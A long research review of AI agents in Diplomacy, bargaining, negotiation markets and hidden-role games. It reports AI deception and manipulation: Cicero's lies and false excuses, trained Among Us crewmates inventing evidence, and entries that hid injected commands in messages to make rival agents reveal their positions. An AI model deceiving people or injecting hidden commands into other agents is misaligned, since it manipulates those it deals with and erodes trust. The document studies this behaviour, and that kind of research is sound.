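Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. The comparison by country is more convincing, because Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

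It did less well at talking:

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages whose sender broke a commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Some of this distrust may have been directed at bots in general. By the end of a game, people were fairly good at telling which players were Cicero. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Cicero's design may also lower its persuasion score. Cicero proposes orders that the recipient is already fairly likely to give, and a suggestion that matches the recipient's original plan does not count as persuasion.

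Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with only Ciceros. In each game, three could talk and four could not. The talkers sent normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old human games in the rest. The best condition added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, which is well within the margin of error. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

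These results support the conclusion that Cicero wins more through tactics than persuasion, but they do not show that its talk is useless. A Cicero is harder to influence than a person because it weighs what it hears against what would benefit the speaker. In the league, Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and that move took place. Cicero's orders at the start of each turn, before any talk, would have produced 2.1 such supports per game. Its final orders produced 2.6, and human players' orders produced 3.5. Talking therefore helped Cicero cooperate, though it still cooperated less than people did.

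### Whether Cicero lied

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.

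One reply is that a message is not a lie if the sender meant it at the time and changed plans later. Cicero replans after every message, so it can promise support, receive a better offer and attack without having planned to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues likewise note that not every broken commitment is a lie. This is a reasonable defence of the broken agreements, but Park and colleagues argue that it fails in the North Sea case, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it reassured England.

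The order of the messages makes this their strongest example, but it does not prove that Cicero was planning to attack England when it offered to help. Cicero does not store a commitment to Germany, only its current plan and the record of its conversations. The plan may have changed while it was talking to England and changed back afterwards. An intent also lists orders without conditions, so it cannot express "I'll defend you if someone invades". The language model may have written that reassurance because people write such things, without any plan behind it. The intents that Cicero computed before each message would show whether it was planning the attack when it made the offer.

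The way Cicero chooses its final orders shows how little a promise binds it. It picks the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

where u is the expected score and τ is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversations. Suppose people who had made a certain promise would keep it 99% of the time and break it 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 99, or about 1.4 percentage points of the game's total score. If breaking it gains more than that, Cicero breaks it. The estimate of u takes no account of messages, so it leaves out the extra anger of a neighbour who has a broken promise in writing. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero does not consider how its talk will affect relationships later in the game.

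Some of Cicero's false statements were unrelated to a change of plan. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents cover only orders, so they don't control what Cicero says about itself or the past. The team tried to limit such inventions by blocking about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet". The girlfriend story may have been an isolated invention, copied from the small talk of human players. Cicero's claim that it hadn't seen a message is more serious, because Cicero made it often and it helped Cicero keep allies it had just let down.

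That excuse fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, which does not require an intention to deceive. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also defines deception by its effects and calls Cicero's classification as deceptive "unambiguous", while accepting that its designers aimed for honesty. If a lie requires a plan to mislead, it remains undecided whether most of the examples are lies.

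Neither definition measures how often Cicero deceived people, and a collection of examples cannot provide a rate. In the count by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did. But only about half of the cases their program flagged were real, and it could not detect betrayals of a general alliance, which are among Park and colleagues' complaints. The evidence suggests that Cicero kept specific promises about moves at least as well as people did, but not that it was honest in everything it wrote.

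The estimates that guided Cicero's play can also help detect other players' lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses them to look for proposals that are likely to be deceptive. An offer is suspicious if it sounds generous but would leave the recipient open to attack.

### Language models without a separate planner

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game of Diplomacy from a written description of the board, without being trained for it. Researchers have tested them mainly against other programs, so their results can't be compared directly with Cicero's league score. *DipLLM* compared a fine-tuned language model with Cicero, but only in games without messages.

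Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each language model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2. The models made many basic errors, and the game software rejected 6% to 14% of their orders. Newer models have since overtaken them all, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

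The language models' style of play was easy to change. Under the basic instructions, one small model left its units in place in 59% of its orders. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, the figure fell to 24%. Similar changes raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. A language model's bold style may therefore come from its instructions, so a study that attributes such a style to self-play needs to keep the instructions the same.

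Talking did not always help the stronger player. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, though there were too few games to confirm this. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also found that negotiation often had counterintuitive effects on models that plan well, such as OpenAI's o1.

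Duffy and colleagues used another language model to compare promises with orders, and found that the four models they tracked broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. These figures are not comparable with the 0.8% for Cicero, which is a share of all messages. Not all the broken promises were betrayals. The models most often broke promises of support and joint attack, which depend on exact orders that the models often got wrong.

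In a separate test, Duffy and colleagues told a model to win over six hostile players, all run by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command hidden in the message shifted the players' loyalties more than twice as far as the best ordinary approach. Like the ring attack on KataGo, the fake command exploits a defect in one kind of opponent, and it would probably only confuse a human player.

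Imitation can also bring a language model's negotiating style closer to people's. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games. Players who discussed moves more, or did more to build rapport, tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 and 0.20, and may arise because players who are doing well have more allies to write to.

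Three language models used these tactics in different proportions from people, and had particular trouble matching how people reassure each other and share personal thoughts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 messages that people had written during turns when they were gaining ground. This brought the models' mix of tactics closer to people's, but the researchers did not test whether it helped the models win.

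## Bargaining: what self-play teaches and what wins in practice

Cicero's designers never rewarded its language model for what its messages achieved. Several teams have trained language models to earn that kind of reward in two-player negotiation, where messages make up most of the game.

In a bargaining problem, two sides try to divide a surplus, and if the talks fail, each gets a fallback, usually nothing. Asking for more raises a player's share of any deal but makes a deal less likely. Go players never face this trade-off, because a game of Go cannot end with both of them losing.

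### One deal under three rewards

In Deal or No Deal, the game Facebook's bots played in 2017, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items. They talk, and then each privately submits a list of the items they will take. If the two lists add up to exactly the items available, each player scores the value of their own list. If not, both score zero.

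Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls.

| Player | Book | Each hat | Each ball | All six items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The best joint deal gives A the book and both hats, for 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 points, and B the three balls, for 9.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, made three versions of this game by changing the reward. A player who scores X while the other scores Y receives X + λY, where λ differs between versions.

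| λ | Kind of game | Rewards for A and B if A gets the book | Rewards for A and B if B gets the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Semi-competitive | 10 and 9 | 6 and 10 |
| 1 | Cooperative | 19 and 19 | 16 and 16 |
| −1 | Strictly competitive | 1 and −1 | −4 and 4 |

With λ = 0, B has a reason to hold out for the book even though it is worth far more to A, whereas with λ = 1, B has a reason to let A have it.

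With λ = −1, A should also fight for the balls. They are worth nothing to A, but every ball A takes keeps three points from B. A now wants each item as much as B does, so no trade can help them both. A player who is about to lose does better by refusing, because failed talks leave both rewards at zero. In this example, no division gives both players the same score, so two rational players would never agree.

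### Training on the better half of its own games

Liao and colleagues started with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old in 2024, and gave it the rules but no sample conversations. In each of up to ten training rounds, two copies of the latest model played 500 games. Every game produced two records, one from each player's side. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate the records with above-average scores.

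This filter was crude at first. The untrained model averaged 0.4 points in the semi-competitive game, and scores are whole numbers, so any record with at least one point passed. The model therefore began by learning from deals that closed, whether good or bad.

The researchers also recruited 60 crowdworkers, who played 1,175 games against various versions of the model and earned money for each point.

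| Game | Partner | Average score before training | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | Its own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive | People | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | Its own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | People | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Two copies could average at most 7.5 points in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. The untrained model did much better with people in the cooperative game because they helped it, for example by telling it which items to propose. The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

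Self-play had left DORA, the Diplomacy agent, with habits that suited only its copies, but in Liao and colleagues' experiment most of the improvement carried over to people. They suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to adapt to itself. A language model may also have learned from so many writers that playing with its own copy is a little like playing with a varied group. That would resemble the training that worked in Overcooked, where agents practised with 96 different partners.

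### Fewer mistakes, same tactics

The trained model scored more because it closed more deals. Copies of the model playing each other reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of semi-competitive games before training and 96.4% afterwards. With people, the rate rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Dividing the model's average score with people by its agreement rate with them gives about 6 points per deal, both before and after training.

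Liao and colleagues checked this by correlating scores with the number of training rounds. For semi-competitive games with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across those that ended in a deal. For games between copies of the model, it was 0.44 across all games and 0.34 across those that ended in a deal, so the model learned to make somewhat better deals with itself, but this improvement did not carry over to people.

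Another sign is that about two thirds of the semi-competitive deals with people were Pareto-optimal both before and after training. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could score more without the other scoring less. For example, if A takes the book and one hat while B takes the other hat and the balls, they score 7 and 9. This deal is not Pareto-optimal, because B's hat is worth nothing to B and would give A three more points.

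The model mostly learned to play by the rules. Training cut formal errors, such as submitting an impossible list, from 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones to fewer than 1%. The model also stopped inventing items and forgetting what it had agreed to. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the conversations, and the rate of inconsistent messages it flagged in semi-competitive games fell from 27% to 6%.

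That last measure includes lies about what an item is worth, and Liao and colleagues contrast the fall with Facebook's bots, which became more deceptive through self-play. But the measure counts both deliberate lies and confusion, so a model that stopped being confused and started to lie a little could produce the same numbers.

The semi-competitive conversations also became shorter and contained fewer distinct words, a mild form of the narrowing that other trained models show. The cooperative ones became longer, and the copies often told each other their exact values.

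Two comparisons make the gains look less impressive. Fine-tuning the same model on 300 games between people gave a score of 4.8 against people, almost the same as ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7. GPT-4, with no training on the game and playing with a copy of itself, averaged 4.3 points in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one. GPT-4 could already do most of what self-play taught GPT-3.5, so the experiment is a poor guide to what self-play would teach a model that rarely breaks the rules.

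### The habit that worked only between copies

Self-play training failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, the only version where self-play has a theoretical guarantee. Copies of the model agreed with each other more and more often, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests with people, it failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games.

The model had learned to submit its list backwards, naming the items the other player should get. In the example, if A intends the usual division, it lists the three balls, and a B with the same habit lists the book and both hats. The two lists cover every item exactly once, so the deal is valid, but A ends up with 0 points and B with 1. A person playing B would list the three balls, and the deal would fail because both players had claimed them.

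Liao and colleagues attribute the habit of listing items backwards to a shortage of usable games. So few games had a positive score that the team also kept valid deals that scored zero, and a few odd successes could then shape the whole model. The reward probably did little to correct the habit, because in the strictly competitive game listing items backwards turns rewards of 1 and −1 into −1 and 1, which is no worse on average. In the semi-competitive game, it turns rewards of 10 and 9 into 0 and 1, so the filter would soon discard such records.

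The guarantee did not help because it applies only to training methods that converge to an equilibrium, and training a model to imitate its own above-average games may not. The model's more serious failure was learning a private convention. Failing to agree matters less, because a player who refuses every deal in this version always gets zero, and no strategy can guarantee more.

### Training that does change tactics

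In 2026, reinforcement fine-tuning changed the tactics of both the buyer with the $56 budget and the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained. Those sellers were trained against fixed buyers, so their tactics changed without self-play.

How hard a self-trained agent bargains depends heavily on how its reward treats a failed negotiation. Suppose a hard seller gets 70% of the surplus but closes 70% of its deals, while a gentle one gets 50% and closes 95%. If a failure earns nothing, the hard seller averages 0.49 and the gentle one 0.475, so training favours hard bargaining. Tabacof and Joglekar's reward subtracted 0.3 for a failure. With that penalty, the hard seller averages 0.40 and the gentle one 0.46, so the same method in the same market would favour gentle bargaining.

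The filter that Liao and colleagues used has a different bias, toward risky play. Once the average score reaches 5.8, it discards every game of a player who always gets 5 points but keeps half the games of a player who gets 9 points half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second player averages only 4.5. A longer run might therefore have taught the model to gamble on hard demands, but the model showed no sign of this in ten rounds.

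The grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that self-play can produce a hard bargaining style. It used one small model in one kind of market, and the result favoured the seller, so what the model learned from self-play also depended on its role.

### Warm agents close more deals

Most of the evidence on whether a hard bargaining style wins comes from agents that follow written instructions. Nobody trained these agents by self-play for the negotiations studied, though the companies that make the underlying models do not publish enough about their training to rule out practice at bargaining.

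For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent faced every other agent twice in each exercise, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The price of the chair could only move money from one side to the other, but the two contracts covered several issues, so the agents could also create value by trading a concession on one issue for one on another.

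The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing understanding of the other side) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). With failed talks included, warmer agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that many entrants had expected a ruthless bot to win.

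Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more. Warmth still helped overall because warm agents reached agreement more often, and dominance lost much of its advantage because it led to more failed talks. This is consistent with the transcripts, in which warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and dominant agents had longer conversations, which tended to end without a deal.

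This is evidence against a hard style among similar agents, with two reservations. First, nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, and the regressions controlled only for dominance. Second, both negotiators were language models. Cicero's imitators were friendly to anyone who wrote a lot, and these agents may have been similarly swayed by thanks and praise. Vaccaro and colleagues did find that the agents' satisfaction ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, which is some evidence that warmth would also please people, but not that they would accept worse terms because of it.

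An earlier version of the paper describes two entries that did especially well. One, "Inject+Voss", hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its satisfaction ratings were in the bottom 4%. The hidden commands, like the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy, would not work on a person.

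The agent in the other entry was instructed to reason in writing before it negotiated, by setting its priorities, working out its walk-away price and guessing what the other side wanted. It kept this analysis hidden. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for satisfaction. This planning was the closest thing in the competition to the lookahead of a board-game program, and the agent that used it also had a style that other agents liked.

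Instructions can also give an agent combinations of traits that are rare in people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent can stay both very warm and very dominant even when the other side is hostile, which people find hard to keep up. So, as in Diplomacy, an agent's surprising manner may come from its instructions rather than its training.

### The model matters more than the manner

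In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them for a week. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and how they wanted to bargain, and then the models negotiated without further help. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

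Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and $65 when Opus was.

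Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those higher asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as a heartbroken cowboy at its owner's request.

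With 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of aggression, but the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had a similar result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each owner. Anthropic re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents fell short mainly because they knew too little about people's preferences. They correctly guessed which of two books a person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

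Other studies also find that the stronger model gets the better price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in simulated retail sales. It also describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, a mistake that a warmer or tougher style would not have prevented. In supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that how models divide the surplus varies with the company that made them. A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models examines which model wins and why, but the announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, 2026), does not name the models or the winner.

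In the two Anthropic markets, "stronger" means a more capable general model, and such models differ in size, data and every stage of training. Opus's better prices therefore can't be attributed to self-play or any other single cause. They do suggest that in future experiments, a self-trained negotiator should at least beat a model of the next size up without self-play training before anyone concludes that its style explains its success.

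### What agents do with the other side's limit

The clearest recent evidence on hard bargaining comes from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that varied only what the agents knew. It tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three kinds of market. Every agent was told to maximise its own gain, and each model was usually paired with copies of itself. The models did not learn from these games, so this was not self-play training.

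In one market, a buyer and a seller haggle over a single item, as with the bag of rice. They take turns making offers, and the player who starts always makes the last one, which the other can only accept or refuse. If both know each other's limits, game theory predicts that the player with the last offer can demand 99 cents of each dollar, because a player who cares only about money will take one cent over nothing. Extra rounds don't change this, because both players know how the last one will end.

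With only one offer allowed, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played almost exactly this way. Its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they started and 0.4% when they responded. When the players could exchange six messages, most models moved towards an even split, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did not. Its sellers still took 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they responded.

Grok 4.7 thus bargains much as one would expect of an agent trained by self-play for profit. In such training, if one copy accepts one cent, the other learns to offer one cent. People often refuse such offers out of anger or a sense of fairness, but an agent that practised only with profit-maximising copies would never learn this. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions and information, divided the surplus almost equally. Since both styles occur in general-purpose models, a hard opening demand does not show that an agent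 was trained by self-play.

Knowing the other side's limit can make a deal both more likely and less fair. With four messages, copies of GPT-5.1 agreed in 70% of negotiations when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and in 93.3% when they knew both limits. But their average fairness score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Erdogan and colleagues calculate this score as 4s(1 − s), where s is one side's share, so an even split scores 1 and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36. An agent that knows the other side's limit can ask for a price very close to it without going past it.

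In the bargaining market, a hard demand only moves money between the players unless the talks fail. In another market, where agents swap goods, it can also reduce the total gain. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 each held plenty of something the other valued more. When they knew only which goods the other preferred, they swapped two units for two and reached the maximum total gain. When they knew exact values, one agent gave one unit for two. That agent did better, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum because a unit stayed with the agent that valued it less.

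Erdogan and colleagues call a counter-offer extractive if it helps the agent that makes it while reducing both the other's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room to make such offers, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counter-offers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's share of the possible surplus rose by 11.1 percentage points, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. Across all the two-good markets, GPT-6 Sol realised 97.7% of the possible gain with rough information and 90.8% with exact information. Sonnet 5's figure rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, despite the example above, because exact values helped it find better trades.

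Hard demands did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one secret price, and a pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price. A pair that demanded too much could lose its whole gain, with no chance to revise its prices. When the agents knew everyone's exact costs and values instead of having only rough information, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers bid less in nine. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gain fell from 94.6% with rough information to 64.1% with exact information, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

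Opus 5.5 was thus among the fairest bargainers in a long conversation and among the most damaging in a sealed auction. Calling a model "hard" or "soft" leaves out much of what determines its behaviour, just as AlphaGo's play looked calm against people and wild against itself. All six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried also did worse in auctions with exact information. The study's error margins reflect differences between markets but not how much a model would vary if it faced the same market again, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

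More information helped in the more complicated markets. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values improved the best offer made for all ten models and the final outcome for nine. A good trade is difficult to find among so many possible ones, and the benefit of finding one outweighed the harder bargaining over it.

### Keeping the limit secret

An agent that learned to reveal its limits to a cooperative copy would be easy to exploit. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), agents negotiated for a user against a scripted opponent. Adding a single sentence that gave away private information reduced the agent's normalised share of the surplus by about 0.3 in negotiations that still ended in a deal. The copies that Liao and colleagues trained for cooperation often disclosed this kind of information. This helped them because both copies received the joint score, but it would hurt the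 same model in a competitive negotiation such as a used-car sale.

Players who hide what they want also miss trades that would help both sides. One remedy is to tell a third party what they want. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain, some of them with a language model as a trusted intermediary that could propose a deal. Most pairs accepted its proposal, and people who had the intermediary were more satisfied with the agreement and thought it fairer. Erdogan and colleagues got nearly the largest possible gains when they gave exact values to a mediator whose job was to maximise the total, while agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with rough information.

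## Lying and detecting lies in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, some players hide which side they are on and have to keep talking to the people they are deceiving, whereas a haggler usually hides only a price limit. One team's win is the other's loss, as in two-player poker, but most players do not know who their teammates are.

### Why finding a werewolf is not enough

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, use a seven-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The others are a Seer, a Doctor and three ordinary villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day, the survivors speak in turn and then vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game.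 The villagers' side wins by removing both werewolves. The werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

One wrong vote usually loses the game for the villagers. After a successful first kill, two werewolves face four villagers. If the villagers then vote out one of their own and the werewolves kill another, two werewolves face two villagers and the werewolves win. If every vote removed a random player and the Doctor never saved anyone, the villagers would have a one in three chance of removing the first werewolf and then a one in four chance of removing the second, so they would win one game in twelve.

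Suppose the Seer finds a werewolf on the first night. The two werewolves can both vote against the Seer, so three of the four villagers must vote together to remove the one the Seer found. A villager therefore needs to read other players and influence their votes. A werewolf needs both skills too, to guess who the Seer is and turn suspicion on someone innocent.

In Avalon, all players stay in until the end of the game. They propose teams for a series of missions and vote on each team, and an evil player who gets onto a team can secretly make its mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. But if the good side wins the missions, the evil side's Assassin can still win the game for evil by naming Merlin, so Merlin has to steer the votes without seeming to know too much.

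Self-play had already produced a strong Avalon player that sent no messages. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) describes this program, DeepRole, which combined counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used in poker programs, with deduction about roles and did better than human players. It had to work out whom to trust from what the others did.

### A trained chooser for a language model's ideas

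Language models are bad at choosing at random. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Every time, it reasoned correctly that it should pick a sign at random, but it picked rock too often. A language model playing a werewolf similarly tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by always protecting Player 0.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the work between a language model and a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The language model sorts the information it receives into facts, likely truths and likely lies, guesses everyone's role, and suggests several different things to do or say. The network then chooses one. During training, the network played with current and past versions of itself and with language models instructed to play in six fixed styles.

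As the Doctor, the trained agent protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, up from 62%, which makes sense because it can't be sure that any other player isn't a werewolf. As a werewolf, it spread its first-night kills almost evenly. Like a poker program's bluffing rate, this trait arises because a predictable choice helps the opponent. But choosing a victim involves no speech, so the trait is not yet a distinctive way of talking.

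In games with six people, the agent won 52% of the time, as did a human in the same position. The language model without the trained chooser won 42%. Each figure is uncertain by 6 to 8 points, and people knew which players were machines. Training against the mixed group beat plain self-play by 4 points on each side of the game, but this could be chance.

The later paper *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) sorts the statements from 1,000 games into a few clusters, starting with three for werewolves and two for each other role. Counterfactual regret minimisation can then calculate how often to use each kind of statement, as it does with bet sizes in poker, and the language model learns to prefer statements that fit this strategy.

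### Rewards for changing minds

Sarkar and colleagues, whose Among Us crewmates fell silent when they all learned together, rewarded the words directly. After each message, the researchers asked every living crewmate how likely each player was to be the impostor. They trained listeners to give the right answer, and paid the speaker

r = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates start at 20%, 30% and 40% and a message moves them to 40%, 50% and 60%, B rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6.

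Crewmates trained this way won twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's rewards for winning and completing tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. When trained on the game's rewards alone, even a model that had already learned to identify impostors soon lost that ability and became equally likely to vote for any player.

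The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and to offer evidence, such as having seen a player leave the room where the body was. Although they were supposed to be the honest side, they also made evidence up, because their reward depended on whether listeners became more suspicious of the right player, not on whether the statement was true.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors with the speaking reward reversed, with each side playing against earlier versions of the other. The impostors learned to talk like crewmates and to answer accusations by accusing someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run, so their discussions remained useful even against opponents trained to disrupt them.

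### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to AlphaZero's arrangement, because a single small model, Qwen3-4B, controls every player. Players on the winning side receive a reward of 1 and those on the losing side receive 0, with a reduction for players who leave early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played them.

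Werewolves that survived to the end hid their identity, for example by posing as the Seer, in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for werewolves that the villagers voted out. Jiang and colleagues present this as a social skill that emerged from training, but they compared survivors with losers, not the model before and after training. The difference shows that concealment correlates with survival, but the model may have been just as good at concealment before training.

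The model also needed a lot of help that AlphaZero did not, and training failed without it. The model first learned to imitate games played by human experts. During training, GPT-5 checked that each statement was in natural language and contained at least some reasoning, and the model earned no reward for a turn if its statement failed. The researchers also stopped training when the talk began to degenerate.

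Someone always wins at Werewolf, so training rewards the winners' messages even when every player writes gibberish. AlphaZero's first games were just as bad, but the rules of Go determined which random moves won. In Werewolf, the listeners' votes determine the winner, and these listeners were copies of the speaker with the same faults.

### What winning and losing fail to teach

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) is the most extensive comparison of rewards in these games. The researchers first rewarded only winning. In each of six games, they trained one player, who took different roles, while fixed language models played everyone else. This was not self-play, because the other players never learned.

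In Werewolf, the trained player's average reward, which is its share of wins, peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf, it ended about where it had started. The best result was in Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, where it ended at 0.63. The Werewolf curve is noisy, so its peak may be partly luck, but a skill the model had really acquired should not have disappeared by the end.

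A win is very weak evidence about the effect of any one sentence. Suppose a well-argued accusation raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference reliably from results alone would take about 1,600 games with the accusation and as many without it. Rewarding the model for naming the werewolves instead gives it immediate feedback on whether it read the conversation correctly.

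Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models separately on role inference. Given part of a game, the models predicted which team each player was on in Avalon, or who the wolves were in Werewolf.

| Model | Avalon, early to late in training | Werewolf, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
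| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Provisional | 0.29 to 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues mark the Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. The other Avalon scores need to be compared with a baseline of 0.60, the score for calling everyone good in the standard five-player game, where three players are good. Werewolf provides better evidence that the model was reading other players, because its gains were larger later in the game. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.42 to 0.53 for the first day, but from 0.34 to 0.75 for the third, when there were more claims and votes to compare.

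Reward for winning did work for one role, Avalon's Assassin. When the trained player always had this role, its results improved steadily, probably because the Assassin's success depends so much on a single guess about who Merlin is. Its messages also became much shorter. It agreed briefly during the missions and focused on the final guess. A simple explanation is that most of what the Assassin said had made no difference to its reward.

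### Moving votes, and training a whole team

To train a player to influence others, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of its messages by having other agents vote on an Avalon team before and after reading each one. Across five models, training raised the share of final votes that matched what the speaker wanted by 11 to 21 percentage points. Gains in steering votes in One Night Werewolf were less consistent, ranging from 2 to 29 points.

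Persuasion can hurt a player who has misjudged the other players' roles. Instructing Qwen3-4B only to plan how to influence other players lowered its win rate on the good side of Werewolf from 21% to 12%. Also instructing it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf raised its win rate to 34%.

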